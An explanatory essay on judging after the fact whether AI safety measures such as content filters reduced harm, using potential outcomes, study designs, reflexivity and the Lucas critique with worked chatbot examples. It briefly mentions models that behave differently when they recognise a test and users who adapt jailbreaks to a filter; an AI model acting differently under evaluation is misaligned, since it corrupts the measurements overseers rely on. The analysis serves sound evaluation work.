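# Judging after the fact whether an AI safety measure worked, when users, developers and the model respond to it

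## What does it mean to say that a safety measure reduced harm?

A safety measure is a change to an AI system already in use, intended to reduce the harm that comes from it. Some measures are technical, such as a filter that blocks certain answers or a new version of the model that refuses dangerous requests more often. Others are rules, such as a minimum age for an account or a legal duty on the company that runs the product. Weeks or months later, a regulator, a journalist or the company itself will want to know whether the measure worked.

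A safety measure reduced harm if there was less harm with it than there would have been without it. A fall in harm after the measure was introduced is not enough to show this, because harm might have fallen anyway, say because the product was losing users for unrelated reasons. Harm might also have been about to double, in which case the measure would count as a success even if harm stayed level. Judging the measure therefore requires a counterfactual, which *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) defines as an if-then statement whose "if" part is untrue, such as "if the company had not installed the filter, then users would have received a certain number of harmful answers that week". Most of the difficulty in judging safety measures arises because nobody observes the "then" part.

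### Potential outcomes

The effect of a safety measure on a unit, such as a user, a chatbot or a country, is Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is the harm that occurs at that unit with the measure and Y(0) is the harm that occurs at the same unit, at the same time, without it. A negative number means less harm. Statisticians call Y(1) and Y(0) the unit's potential outcomes, and Imbens (2022) recounts in *Causality in Econometrics* that Donald Rubin put this notation at the centre of the field in 1974. Imbens describes causal inference as a missing-data problem because one of the two values is always missing, since a chatbot, for example, either has a filter this week or lacks it.

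Because of this gap, researchers mostly estimate average effects instead of effects on single units. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) illustrates the limits of an average with an invented table of 20 members of Zeus's family, which lists whether each would die with a heart transplant and whether each would die without one. Ten would die if everyone had a transplant and ten would die if no one did, so the average effect is zero. Yet the transplant would kill six family members and save six others. A safety measure could likewise protect some users and expose others to harm even if its average effect is zero.

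A real investigator would never see that table, only who had the transplant and who died. In those data, 7 of the 13 recipients died, compared with 3 of the 7 others, which makes transplants look harmful. If the sicker relatives were the ones who got new hearts, we would expect to see this even if the operation had no average effect.

Evaluators have to choose which units to average the effect over and how to weight them. They usually report the average effect on the treated, meaning the units that actually got the measure. This is written E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D = 1], where E stands for an average and D = 1 marks those units. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the choice of weights with the 2014 expansion of Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme. California was 4.5% of the states that expanded that year but held 27.7% of their adults,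 so it gets much more weight in an average over people than in an average over states. Similarly, if one chatbot had most of the market, it would get more weight in an average over users than in an average over chatbots.

### Identification, and looking back as against looking ahead

Heckman (2008), in *Econometric Causality*, separates three tasks that people often confuse: defining the counterfactual, asking whether perfect, unlimited data would reveal it, and estimating it from the data available. The second task is called identification. Data identify an effect if, together with stated assumptions, they fix a single value for it. Hünermund and Bareinboim (2019), in *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics*, describe identification as rewriting a causal question until it contains only quantities that someone can observe after the fact. If no such rewriting exists, a bigger dataset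 doesn't help. For example, if a filter went live on every account at once, even a billion chat logs from the following week would include none without the filter.

The claim that a safety measure reduced harm depends on an identification assumption, which the data cannot fully check. Sceptical readers of any evaluation do well to look for such assumptions before they consider the sample size or the error bars.

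All of this concerns ex post inference, which means estimating a measure's effect from data on past events. Ex ante prediction means forecasting what a measure will do at another time, place or scale. Heckman distinguishes three problems for policy analysts: evaluating an intervention that has already happened, forecasting its effect in a new environment, and forecasting the effect of an intervention that nobody has ever tried. Solving the first does not by itself solve the other two. *Forecasting Causal Effects of Future Interventions* (2024) makes this point about public health policies such as lockdowns and vaccination campaigns, whose evaluations hold for the people and period that supplied the data. Similarly, a filter that reduced harmful answers one March may do little the next March, when the underlying model and its users are different. Heckman criticizes much of the statistical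 literature for treating an intervention as a black box, measuring the effect of the whole package without finding out which part produced it. Such an estimate is of little use for forecasting, but it may be enough for the narrower question of what effect a past measure had.

### Harm here, or harm everywhere

"Reduced harm" is also ambiguous about where the harm fell. The in-scope effect is the change in harm on the product or in the place where the measure applies. The total effect is the change in harm everywhere, once everyone has responded. If there are several chatbots and only chatbot A has a filter, the in-scope effect is the harm at A with the filter minus the harm at A without it. The total effect is the sum of the changes in harm that A's filter causes at every chatbot and anywhere else the harm might turn up.

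The in-scope effect and the total effect are equal whenever the filter on A changes nothing outside A, but they can also have opposite signs. A company answering for its own product may reasonably report the in-scope effect, while a legislator deciding whether to require the filter presumably cares about the total. Statistical techniques can't settle which effect is the right one to estimate, and many disputes about whether a measure "worked" seem to arise because people have chosen different ones.

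### What the usual estimates assume

The first assumption is consistency, which means that the outcome observed at a unit with the measure is the Y(1) of the definition. This makes sense only if there is one well-defined version of the measure. *Causal Inference* gives an example in which Zeus might survive a transplant by one surgeon and die after a transplant by another, so "the effect of a transplant" has no single meaning. The same problem arises with a content filter that is strict in English and lax in Hindi, or one whose blocking threshold changes every few days, so the investigator has to specify which version of the filter is meant.

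No interference is the assumption that one unit's treatment does not affect other units' outcomes. In the textbook's example, the assumption fails if Hera's heart transplant upsets Zeus so badly that he does not survive his own. Y(1), Zeus's outcome if treated, is then undefined unless we also specify whether Hera was treated. For chatbots, we would have to write the harm at B as a function of both whether B has a filter and whether A has one.

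An investigator who uses units without the measure as a stand-in for the missing Y(0) must also assume that the two groups are comparable, meaning that both would have had the same average harm without the measure (E[Y(0) | D = 1] = E[Y(0) | D = 0]). Companies tend to put safety measures where harm is more likely, which violates this assumption. *Causal Inference* gives a medical example in which doctors prescribe aspirin mainly to people at high risk of heart disease. Aspirin halves the death rate in the example, but the people taking it still die more often than the rest. A weaker form of the assumption, which Imbens calls the workhorse of the field, requires comparability only among units with the same recorded characteristics. It helps only to the extent that the records include the characteristics that matter.

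Parallel trends is weaker in a different direction. The groups may start from different levels, as long as harm would have changed by the same amount in both had nobody introduced the measure. Let Y₁ be the outcome in the period before and Y₂ the outcome in the period after. The assumption is then

E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | D = 1] = E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | D = 0].

The parallel trends assumption can hold even when the groups differ greatly. Renson and Westreich (2025), in *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?*, give a case in which the treated group's risk without treatment would have been 40%, four times the other group's 10%. The assumption still holds because the risks started at 35% and 5%, so both would have risen by five points. But Renson and Westreich worry that "the same change" depends on the scale. Suppose chatbot B, with no safety measure, drifts from 500 harmful answers a week to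 400, while chatbot A starts at 1,000 and gets a filter. Without the filter, A would have fallen to 900 if it had lost the same number of harmful answers as B, or to 800 if it had shrunk by the same proportion. If A is at 400 after the filter, the filter prevented 500 harmful answers a week in the first case and 400 in the second. Both cases satisfy parallel trends, and there is usually no logical reason to prefer one.

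The last assumption is that the investigator measures the outcome in the same way before and after. The count of harmful answers usually comes from a classifier, a second program that flags them. Suppose the model gives 1,000 harmful answers every week and the classifier catches 80% of them, until an update in the week of the launch lowers that share to 60%. The recorded count drops from 800 to 600 with no change in harm. The problem is worse if the company builds the filter from the same classifier that does the counting. At the 80% rate, the filter removes the 800 answers the classifier can detect, and the recorded count falls to zero while 200 harmful answers a week remain.

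### Four study designs

Each common design uses a different substitute for the missing Y(0) and relies on a different part of the list above. All of them need consistency and steady measurement.

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the measure. A company might flip a coin for every account and switch the filter on for heads. The result of the flip doesn't depend on who the user is, so the two groups should differ only by chance, and in a large trial those differences average out. *Causal Inference* gives the example of research assistants who misread their instructions and treat the wrong half of the participants, and notes that the expected result would be the same. Randomising therefore makes the groups comparable by design, without the need to assume parallel trends, but it does not rule out interference.

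A before-and-after comparison uses a unit's own past as the counterfactual. Baker and colleagues state that this assumes the outcome would have stayed constant over time without the measure. That is a strong assumption for a product whose user base and underlying model both change from month to month. But the method needs no comparison group, so it doesn't require assuming that two groups are alike. It requires assuming no interference between units only if the result is read as the total effect.

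Difference-in-differences relaxes the assumption of constancy. The investigator takes the change among treated units and subtracts the change among untreated ones over the same period. To see why this should give the right answer, split the average effect on the treated in two:

E[Y₂(1) | D = 1] − E[Y₂(0) | D = 1].

By consistency, the first term is the observed outcome of the treated units in the later period. The second is the missing counterfactual. Under parallel trends, the investigator can construct it by adding the untreated units' change between the two periods to the treated units' earlier level. That earlier level is usable only if there was no anticipation, meaning that the measure affected no one before it began. A company would violate this condition if it quietly tightened its model in the weeks before a well-publicised launch. If there is interference, the untreated units no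 longer show what happens without the measure.

The design goes back to the 1840s and is now, according to Baker and colleagues, the most common one for estimating causal effects in the social sciences. Renson and Westreich think it is trusted more than it deserves. It relies on parallel trends, which is a claim about the shape of two curves and not about how units came to be treated, yet people often class it with natural experiments, in which something close to a lottery assigns the treatment. They add that if assignment really was as good as random, comparing the groups afterwards would be enough. This seems right, so an evaluator of a safety measure has to argue for parallel trends case by case, from knowledge of the products, and cannot rely on the method's reputation.

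Synthetic control suits cases where a single large unit adopts a measure and no other unit closely resembles it. As Abadie (2021) explains in *Using Synthetic Controls*, the investigator takes a pool of untreated units and finds weights, none negative and summing to one, so that the weighted average tracks the treated unit as closely as possible before the measure. That average then serves as the counterfactual, and the estimated effect in each later period is the treated unit's outcome minus the average. Abadie and two colleagues used the method to study California's 1988 tobacco control programme, excluding from the pool several states that had introduced large tobacco programmes or tax rises of their own. Instead of parallel trends, the investigator assumes that a weighted average that matched the treated unit beforehand would have continued to match it without the measure. The method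 still requires that there be no anticipation and no interference, and the effect has to be large compared with the outcome's usual fluctuations.

Abadie also notes that the units most similar to the treated one make the best comparison but are often the ones its treatment spills over onto. A study of German reunification in 1990 compared West Germany's income per head with a blend of other rich countries that included Austria. If reunification hurt Austria too, the blend's income is too low and the estimate understates the damage to West Germany. Researchers who know the likely direction of the spillover can still use the biased estimate as a bound on the true effect.

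### Two chatbots, and nobody reacts

Suppose that chatbots A and B each give 1,000 harmful answers a week. The developer of A installs a filter, and the next week A gives 400 while B still gives 1,000. Assume also, as we could not in a real case, that A would have given 1,000 again without the filter, that everyone keeps using the same chatbot in the same way, that the filter does not change, and that the count is accurate in both weeks.

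The before-and-after comparison gives 400 − 1,000 = −600. Difference-in-differences gives (400 − 1,000) − (1,000 − 1,000) = −600. A synthetic control with B as the only unit in its pool must put all its weight on B, and also gives 400 − 1,000 = −600. If the developer had instead randomised the filter across half of A's users, the filtered half would have received 200 harmful answers and the other half 500, a gap of 300, or 600 for the whole user base. The true in-scope effect is a fall of 600. The total effect is also a fall of 600, since the two chatbots together went from 2,000 harmful answers to 1,400 and would have stayed at 2,000 without the filter.

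The agreement comes from the suppositions. The four observed numbers could be the same even if A had been about to lose a fifth of its harmful answers anyway, because a group of its heaviest abusers had grown bored. The counterfactual would then be 800, and the filter would have prevented 400 answers. The before-and-after comparison and difference-in-differences would both still give 600, and the weekly counts would not reveal the error.

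That error comes from outside events. Other errors can arise because users, developers and the model may respond to the measure itself. Their responses would make the system reflexive, in the sense that *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (Polakow, Gebbie and Flint, 2023) applies to markets. Users may take their requests from A to B, which could violate the assumption of no interference. Developers may keep adjusting the filter while the study runs, which could violate the consistency assumption because there would no longer be one version of the measure to evaluate. The model may behave differently when it recognises a test, which could violate the assumption that the outcome is measured the same way before and after.

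## What is reflexivity, and why might it limit causal inference?

A system is reflexive if its members respond to what people measure, predict or do about it, and their responses change it. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) imagined a sound bank in 1932 whose depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent. They queue to withdraw their money, the queue alarms more depositors, and within two days the bank is insolvent. A comet's orbit is not reflexive because, as Merton pointed out, predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its path.

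Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. He called the opposite case a "suicidal prophecy". Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, quotes a stock example of the latter from a 1963 article by the philosopher Roger Buck. An economist forecasts a wheat glut and lower prices, so growers plant something else and the glut doesn't happen.

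Merton also gave a real case in which the direction of causation was in question. White trade unionists of his day kept Black workers out of their unions, saying that Black workers broke strikes. Merton argued that they broke strikes because the unions shut them out. A correlation between exclusion and strikebreaking fits both accounts. His evidence was that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from industries where unions had admitted Black workers. That is fairly good evidence, although those unions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

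The idea has had many names since. Karl Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", after the prophecy that led Oedipus to fulfil it, and *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) treats this as Merton's concept rediscovered or renamed. Under the related Goodhart's law, as Polakow and colleagues explain it, a pattern in the data is likely to break down once someone uses it to steer what people do. They list it with Campbell's law, a similar warning about social statistics that officials use to make decisions, and the Lucas critique, the argument that economic relationships shift when policy does. The investor George Soros made reflexivity central to his account of markets. In *Fallibility, Reflexivity and the Human Uncertainty Principle* (2014), he concedes to his critics that it is common sense, but complains that economists ignored it because they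 wanted laws as universal as Newton's.

Philosophers disagree about how to define a reflexive prediction. Buck required, among other things, that people would believe the prediction and act on it, and that a different audience would have made a true prediction false or a false one true. Harel objects that nobody can verify such a counterfactual, and instead compares a theory's predictions from before people believed it with those from after. But he also requires that people's reaction was enough to make the later prediction false. Establishing that still means working out what would have happened without the reaction, so his definition seems to need a counterfactual too. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, counts a prediction as reflexive if publishing it makes the event more or less likely. This definition suits harm from AI better, since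 users' responses will usually raise or lower the rate of harm.

### Can a published forecast still be right?

A published forecast can be correct in a reflexive system, even though growers react again each time the forecaster revises it to allow for their reaction. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved this in 1954, and Herbert Simon gave a similar proof for election polls. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) sums up the argument in the equation p = R(P), where P is the published forecast, p is the price that results, and the function R describes how people react. The forecast is correct if R(P) = P.

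Suppose wheat growers expect last year's price of $8 if they hear no forecast, and the price then turns out to be $5. If they believe a forecast of P dollars, they plant more wheat the higher P is, and the price turns out to be 9 − 0.5P dollars. An economist who publishes a forecast of $5 will be wrong, because the price will be $6.50, but a published forecast of $6 will be right.

The general proof requires the price to have a lowest and a highest possible value, and R to be continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the resulting price jump. When the forecast is the lowest possible price, the resulting price must be at or above it, and when the forecast is the highest, the resulting price must be at or below it. The curve of resulting prices therefore starts on or above the line p = P and ends on or below it. Because the curve has no jumps, it must meet the line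 somewhere, and the forecast at that point is correct.

Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, later corrected Buck, who had taken them to mean that a forecaster who keeps revising will eventually arrive at a correct forecast. That happens in the wheat example, but not always. If the price were 18 − 2P, and never below zero, a forecaster who started at $5 and kept publishing the resulting price as the next forecast would go through 8, 2, 14, 0 and 18, then alternate between 0 and 18 forever. A first forecast of $6 would still have been correct.

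Palacio-Vera notes that to find that forecast, the forecaster has to know R, including how far people will believe the forecast, and so may never find it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a correct forecast may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. Harel disputes the assumption of continuity. In a town with ten voters, a candidate's share can take only eleven values, and shops charge $39.99 because they expect demand to drop suddenly at $40. He grants that a correct forecast may still exist in such cases, since the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

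No forecast can be right if people can falsify it and want to. Grunberg and Modigliani compared this to a game of matching coins in which one player must show his coin first, and they thought it had little practical importance. Harel disagrees, and suggests that firms facing a price cap may create shortages to discredit the official who set it, though he admits such cases are hard to verify. The situation seems fairly common with AI filters, because people who write jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, do so after seeing how the filter behaves.

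These results are all about forecasts. Someone judging last month's filter doesn't need a forecast that stays accurate once published, because the users have already reacted. The question for them is whether reflexivity also makes it hard to tell what caused what in the past.

### The argument about financial markets

Polakow and colleagues argue that it does. They start from one-way causation, the assumption that A causes B and B does not act back on A. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, "A causes B" is written

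P(B = b | do(A = a)) > P(B = b).

Here P is probability, and "do" means that someone sets A to the value a from outside, rather than observing that A has that value. The inequality means that setting A to a makes B = b more likely. (The printed equation in *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* swaps A and B, although the text and diagram beside it have A causing B.) In the paper's example, A is investors' interest in an asset and B is a movement in its price.

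The rival reading is that B causes A, because a rising price attracts investors:

P(A = a | do(B = b)) > P(A = a).

Both inequalities can be true at once, and in a reflexive market they probably often are. Polakow and colleagues claim that a market in which A causes B, with some feedback from B, looks the same in the data as one in which B causes A, with some feedback from A. Only an intervention can tell the two markets apart, and they add in a footnote that even this works only under certain conditions.

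Records alone may not show whether a safety measure caused a problem or was a response to it. Suppose a company reviews 100 weeks of records. Its filter was strict for 50 weeks and lax for the other 50, and complaints were high in 40 of the strict weeks and 10 of the lax ones. The strict filter may have caused complaints by blocking harmless requests, or complaints about harmful answers may have led the company to make the filter strict. Both explanations fit the records equally well, since complaints were high in 80% of strict weeks and the filter was strict in 80% of high-complaint weeks.

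Now suppose the company sets the filter each week by flipping a coin. If strictness causes complaints, they will be high in 80% of the weeks when the coin makes the filter strict. If complaints cause strictness, they can no longer do so once the coin sets the filter, and they will be high in 50% of the strict weeks, the same as in other weeks. Without a coin, the company can sometimes tell which is the cause by checking which came first, but a company that expects complaints after a bad news story may tighten its filter before they arrive.

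Installing a safety measure is therefore not always an intervention in the sense of the do-operator. If a company installs a filter because harm is rising, harm has influenced the filter, and the filter also influences harm.

Polakow and colleagues accept that analysts commonly tolerate dampening feedback, in which the response works against the original change, without invalidating their ex post inferences. For example, traders who discover that a signal predicts returns will trade on it until most of the profit is gone. They consider self-reinforcing feedback dangerous. In bubbles and bank runs, for instance, a relationship can become real because enough people believe in it, and it is then unclear what it would mean to call the relationship spurious. Palacio-Vera makes a similar distinction between people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, such as drivers avoiding a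 traffic jam, and people who do the same, such as depositors in a bank run.

Suppose a filter at first removes 300 harmful answers a week, and each round of responses to the filter then changes the weekly count by g times the change in the round before. The total change in the weekly count is −300(1 + g + g² + …), which equals −300/(1 − g) if g is between −1 and 1.

If abusers rephrase their requests and get back half of what they lost, the company blocks half of that, and so on, then g is −0.5 and harm ends up lower by 200 answers. If some abusers give up and stop sharing tricks, so that each round removes half as many answers as the last, then g is 0.5 and the final fall is 600. At g = 1 or above, the sum grows without limit. Below −1, each response overshoots the one before and the count swings more and more widely. There is therefore a definite effect to measure only if the feedback is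 weak enough, whether it reinforces the initial change or dampens it.

Polakow and colleagues conclude that if markets are not reflexive enough for it to matter, one-way causal analysis is valid but mostly "limited to ex post causal inference", because participants adapt to its findings. If markets are strongly reflexive, they conclude, the analysis goes wrong even about the past. Quoting only the first conclusion makes ex post inference sound safer than they think it is.

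*Ex Ante Facts, Causal Structures, and Prediction* (Harris, 2025) suggests why explaining the past may not help with forecasting. A price index shows that prices have risen, but not why. To forecast, we need to know a causal structure, as we do with a seesaw, where pushing down one end raises the other. Social life has such structures too. Harris's example is a university's 11 a.m. coffee break, which lets us predict where the students will be. But the break lasts only as long as people keep taking it. Users' habits around a filter are presumably more like the coffee break than the seesaw.

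Polakow and colleagues also describe markets as open systems, a term they take from the economist Tony Lawson. They call a system closed if its events are regular and predictable, and open if prediction is not regularly possible. This doesn't add much to the argument, because if "open" just means "hard to predict", calling markets open cannot explain why they are hard to predict. Lawson's idea of a "demi-regularity" is more useful, meaning a pattern that holds for a while and then breaks down, sometimes for good.

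### The population model

Polakow and colleagues illustrate their case with a model from ecology. Let x be the size of an animal population, which could also stand for the logarithm of a price or the accumulated profit of a trading strategy. In continuous time x changes at the rate rx(K − x), where K is the size that the environment can support and r sets the speed of growth. A population that follows this rule moves smoothly to K and stays there. If it changes in separate steps, the rule becomes

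xₙ₊₁ = xₙ · exp[r(K − xₙ)].

The population still grows when it is below K and shrinks when it is above, but the correction now comes a step late and can overshoot. With K = 1, x settles down as long as r is less than 2. As r rises above 2, x swings between two values, then four, and at still higher r it may never repeat. At r = 3, a population that starts at 0.50 will be at 0.22 after seven steps, while one that starts at 0.51 will be at 0.59.

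They then add a second population, y, and let each affect the other:

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ · exp[rₓ(Kₓ − xₙ − a(y→x) · yₙ)]

yₙ₊₁ = yₙ · exp[rᵧ(Kᵧ − yₙ − a(x→y) · xₙ)].

The number a(y→x) measures how strongly y holds x back, and a(x→y) measures the reverse. As r increases, a plot of x splits into more and more values and then becomes erratic. From this they conclude that even someone who knew both the equations and y with certainty could not easily predict x at every r.

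That is correct, but it has little to do with two-way causation. In the published plot, a(y→x) is −0.1 and a(x→y) is zero, so y affects x but x does not affect y. The effect of y is also not the main cause of the oscillations. With the plot's other settings, x would begin to oscillate at an r of about 2.11 without that effect, and begins at about 1.90 with it. The model does contain feedback, since each population's size affects its own growth. But the oscillations start because this self-limiting feedback overshoots, and the authors treat self-limiting feedback as mostly harmless.

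The model also shows a failure of prediction, which is a different thing from a failure of identification. To see the difference, take logarithms of the equation for x:

ln(xₙ₊₁/xₙ) = rₓKₓ − rₓ · xₙ − rₓ · a(y→x) · yₙ.

An investigator who knew the form of this equation and had exact records of x and y would have three unknowns to find: rₓKₓ, rₓ and rₓ · a(y→x). Three successive steps would normally supply enough equations to solve for them. The same procedure applied to y would give a(x→y) = 0. The investigator could then tell from the records, without intervening, that causation runs from y to x.

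This works when the populations are erratic, because x and y keep taking new values. Once x has settled at 1.05 and y at 1, every step gives the same equation, so the investigator can't separate the causes despite being able to predict both populations perfectly. The model therefore doesn't support the claim about identification, though this doesn't prove that markets are easy to analyse, because real data are noisy and nobody knows the true form of the equations.

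Polakow and colleagues suggest changing the model's interaction terms at random, and they believe that market participants can alter the causal relationships themselves. If traders' learning kept changing a(y→x), the model would represent reflexivity more closely, and there would be no fixed value to recover. But the published plot holds the terms constant.

Unpredictability can also undermine ex post inference because, outside a randomised trial, the estimate of the missing Y(0) is a kind of forecast. Synthetic control, for instance, assumes that a weighted average of untreated units will follow the path the treated unit would have taken without treatment. The populations that started at 0.50 and 0.51 were nearly identical, yet they drifted apart without any treatment. An investigator who used one as the counterfactual for the other would have reported an effect where there was none.

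### Checking a model that might be reflexive

Polakow and colleagues want analysts to keep using causal models, but recommend that whoever checks a model begin by accepting that reflexivity may make it fail. The checker should treat any regularity as probable and liable to change, then identify the mechanism behind it and the conditions under which it would continue or stop. They think causal graphs are a good place to start, because drawing one requires the analyst to state what is supposed to cause what. Someone should challenge those assumptions, and the checker should work out the consequences if the model failed.

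For a filter, this might mean writing down the assumption that the filter affects harm and harm does not affect the filter, then checking the company's records for weeks in which a rise in harm led staff to tighten it. The estimate might also depend on users not having learned which phrasings get through, so the checker would look for signs that they had. These habits are sensible, but they don't quantify the filter's effect or set a threshold for how much reflexivity is too much, and the authors call the proposals imperfect.

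### How far markets resemble deployed AI

Polakow and colleagues make this argument about markets and do not discuss AI safety measures. It applies to a chatbot only to the extent that the chatbot and its users share the features that make causal inference difficult in markets.

Some of those features are clearly present. Many users act strategically, and someone who wants a blocked answer has reason to study the filter, much as a trader has reason to study a rival's strategy. Age limits and legal duties are public, and anyone with an account can probe a filter by trying different prompts. Users can also learn quickly, because anyone who sees a prompt that works can copy it.

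Whether the model itself can react is more contested. Harel holds that humans are the only known agents who act on beliefs to reach their goals, though he allows that advanced AI systems could be agents too. He describes an old dispute about a missile that changes course after a computer predicts it will miss. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum thought this was no different in principle from the wheat growers' reaction, but Buck replied that the missile was following instructions and had no beliefs. An evaluator doesn't need to settle this dispute, because if a model behaves differently when its input contains signs of a test, the measurement is inaccurate whether or not the model believes anything.

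Other features of markets are weaker or missing for chatbots. Beliefs about a price help to set that price, so they can reinforce themselves directly. Beliefs about a chatbot mostly do not affect the harm it causes in this direct way. If users believe that a filter works, some of them may stop trying to get past it, but their belief does not make a dangerous answer less dangerous.

Reflexivity may also make some safety measures harder to evaluate than others. Polakow and colleagues expect it to cause more trouble in asset pricing, where the market produces the inputs to a model, than in corporate finance, where analysts often assume that the inputs come from outside. By the same reasoning, a filter that staff adjust every week in response to the latest harm count should be harder to evaluate than an age limit that takes effect once, on a date fixed long in advance.

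The biggest difference from financial markets is that a developer can intervene. A developer can assign a filter to accounts at random, log every request and every change to the filter, and switch the filter off again to see whether harm returns, whereas nobody can give half of all traders a different history of prices. Random assignment can distinguish between the rival causal explanations.

Only the developer has these powers, though. A regulator may see only weekly totals, and a new law usually applies to every account on the same day. Rolling back a measure also doesn't undo its effects on users. If people learned in March how to get around a filter, they will still know how after the company removes it in April, so harm in April may not match what it would have been if the filter had never existed.

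## Can a cause be identified when its effect acts back on it?

Researchers can identify a cause's effect from data even when the effect acts back on the cause, provided that something else also moves the cause. Economists have long worked on this problem because many of the things they study cause each other. The price of wheat, for example, affects how much people buy, which in turn affects the price. In 1943, the economist Trygve Haavelmo worked out what a pair of equations for such a system means and how to use it to answer policy questions (Pearl, 2014, *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*).

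### A filter that responds to harm

Let H be the number of harmful answers that a chatbot gives in a week, and let S be the strictness of its filter on some numerical scale. Suppose that

H = 100 − 2S + u

S = 0.2H + v.

The equation for H describes the users and the model. Each extra point of strictness prevents two harmful answers, and u stands for everything else that moves harm, such as a new jailbreak. The equation for S describes the developer, who adds 0.2 points of strictness for every harmful answer. Everything else that affects strictness, such as a change of staff, goes into v. Both u and v average zero and are independent of each other. Their variances, which measure how widely they vary, are 10 and 1. Harm and strictness adjust to each other within the week, so both equations hold at once. Solving them together gives

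H = (100 − 2v + u)/1.4

S = (20 + v + 0.2u)/1.4.

In an average week, then, the chatbot gives 71.4 harmful answers and the filter's strictness is 14.3.

An analyst with years of weekly records might regress H on S to find the straight line that best predicts harm from strictness. The slope of that line is the covariance of H and S divided by the variance of S. A new jailbreak raises harm and leads the developer to tighten the filter, so u moves H and S in the same direction, while v moves them in opposite directions. The covariance is (−2 × 1 + 0.2 × 10)/1.4², which is zero, so the slope is also zero and the filter looks useless even though it reduces harm. If the variance of u were 20, the slope would be about +1.1 and the filter would look harmful.

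More weeks of records would not help, for the reason Polakow and colleagues give. If all the random terms are normally distributed, exactly the same statistical pattern could appear in the records of a company whose filter does nothing and whose staff ignore harm when they set it.

Now suppose the developer adds a random number to the filter's strictness each week. When that number is one point higher, S ends up 0.71 higher and H ends up 1.43 lower. Dividing the change in harm by the change in strictness gives −1.43/0.71 = −2, the true effect of a point of strictness. Economists call the random number an instrument, meaning a variable that changes the cause, is unrelated to the other influences on the outcome, and affects the outcome only through the cause. *Causality and Econometrics* (Heckman and Pinto, 2022) shows that the same division works for two-way causation in general, including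 in nonlinear equations. The developer's response to harm can be measured the same way. If a jailbreak happens to go viral one week, and the developer notices it only through the rise in harm, dividing the change in strictness by the change in harm would give 0.2, the developer's response to a point of harm.

The developer may not need to randomise. If it has written down its rule for setting the filter, it already knows the 0.2, so it can calculate v = S − 0.2H for every past week and use v as the instrument. This works only if u and v are independent. They would not be if staff sometimes tightened the filter because they had heard about a jailbreak before it showed up in the harm count.

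### Three answers to three questions

The example gives three numbers for the effect of one point of strictness: 0, −2 and −1.43. Each is the correct answer to a different question.

Zero is the right number for predicting harm from the filter's strictness. If all we learn is that the filter was a point stricter than usual last week, we shouldn't change our guess about harm that week, because strict weeks are also the weeks in which something had gone wrong.

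The −2 is the effect on average H of setting the filter one point stricter and holding it there regardless of harm. Pearl writes this with the do-operator, as the change in average H for each unit of do(S). He credits Haavelmo with seeing that an equation's coefficient is an answer to this kind of question, which Haavelmo described as one of government planning, not passive prediction. The distinction was slow to catch on, and as late as 1992 the economist Arthur Goldberger and the statistician Nanny Wermuth argued over what such a coefficient means, each quoting Haavelmo against the other. Pearl thinks both were right, because the coefficient has a clear causal meaning but doesn't describe any statistical pattern in the data.

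The −1.43 is the total change in harmful answers when a regulator persuades the developer to run the filter one point stricter than it otherwise would, but leaves the developer free to react. The extra point prevents two harmful answers. The developer sees less harm and relaxes the filter by 0.4 points, so 0.8 harmful answers come back, the developer tightens a little again, and so on. The total is −2 × (1 − 0.4 + 0.16 − …) = −2/1.4 ≈ −1.43. This dampening feedback makes the total effect of the regulator's push smaller than the filter's direct effect of −2 per point.

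Heckman and Pinto object to Pearl's definition of the effect, which deletes the equation for S and assumes that the other equation stays the same. They find this assumption hard to believe in many economic settings, where no one can switch off half of a market. It is much easier to believe for a chatbot, because the developer can freeze the filter for a month. Heckman and Pinto also point out that the two equations must have a joint solution. The equations in this example have one because the feedback is weak enough.

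### When people learn the policy

The example assumed that each point of strictness prevents two harmful answers no matter how the developer sets the filter. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that economists had no good reason to make this sort of assumption when they advised governments. They estimated their models' coefficients from past data, then used the same coefficients to predict the effects of a new policy. But the coefficients summarise people's decisions, which depend partly on what people expect the government to do. If people learn that the policy has changed, they will decide differently, and the coefficients will change too.

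This is a harder problem than two-way causation. Lucas argued that even if economists had estimated the old coefficients perfectly, the true coefficients would be different after the change.

One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for investment, which lets a company subtract part of the cost of new equipment from its tax bill. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effects of such credits as if companies expected them to be permanent. A company that expects the credit to end next year has an extra reason to buy equipment now. Lucas calculated that if the credit was typically off for five years and then on for one, switching it on would increase the equipment companies wanted by about 4.5 times as much as a permanent credit would. In the most extreme case he considered, the ratio was about 7.

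Henschen (2025), in *Some problems of causal inference in agent-based macroeconomics*, summarises the Lucas critique as the claim that people anticipate a policy and adapt in ways that counteract it. This summary is too narrow, because expectations can also make a policy more powerful, as the tax credit shows. Henschen worries that nobody can measure expectations well enough to include them in a model, so they may distort the estimated effects of other variables.

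The critique's most famous target was the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. In Lucas's model, sellers who see the price of their product rise can't tell whether demand for it has grown or all prices are rising, so they produce more when inflation is higher than they expected. As long as average inflation stays the same, higher inflation will reliably go with higher output in the records. But if the government raises inflation permanently, sellers come to expect it and the extra output disappears. A filter that works mainly because abusers don't yet know which phrasings it blocks might similarly stop working once they find out.

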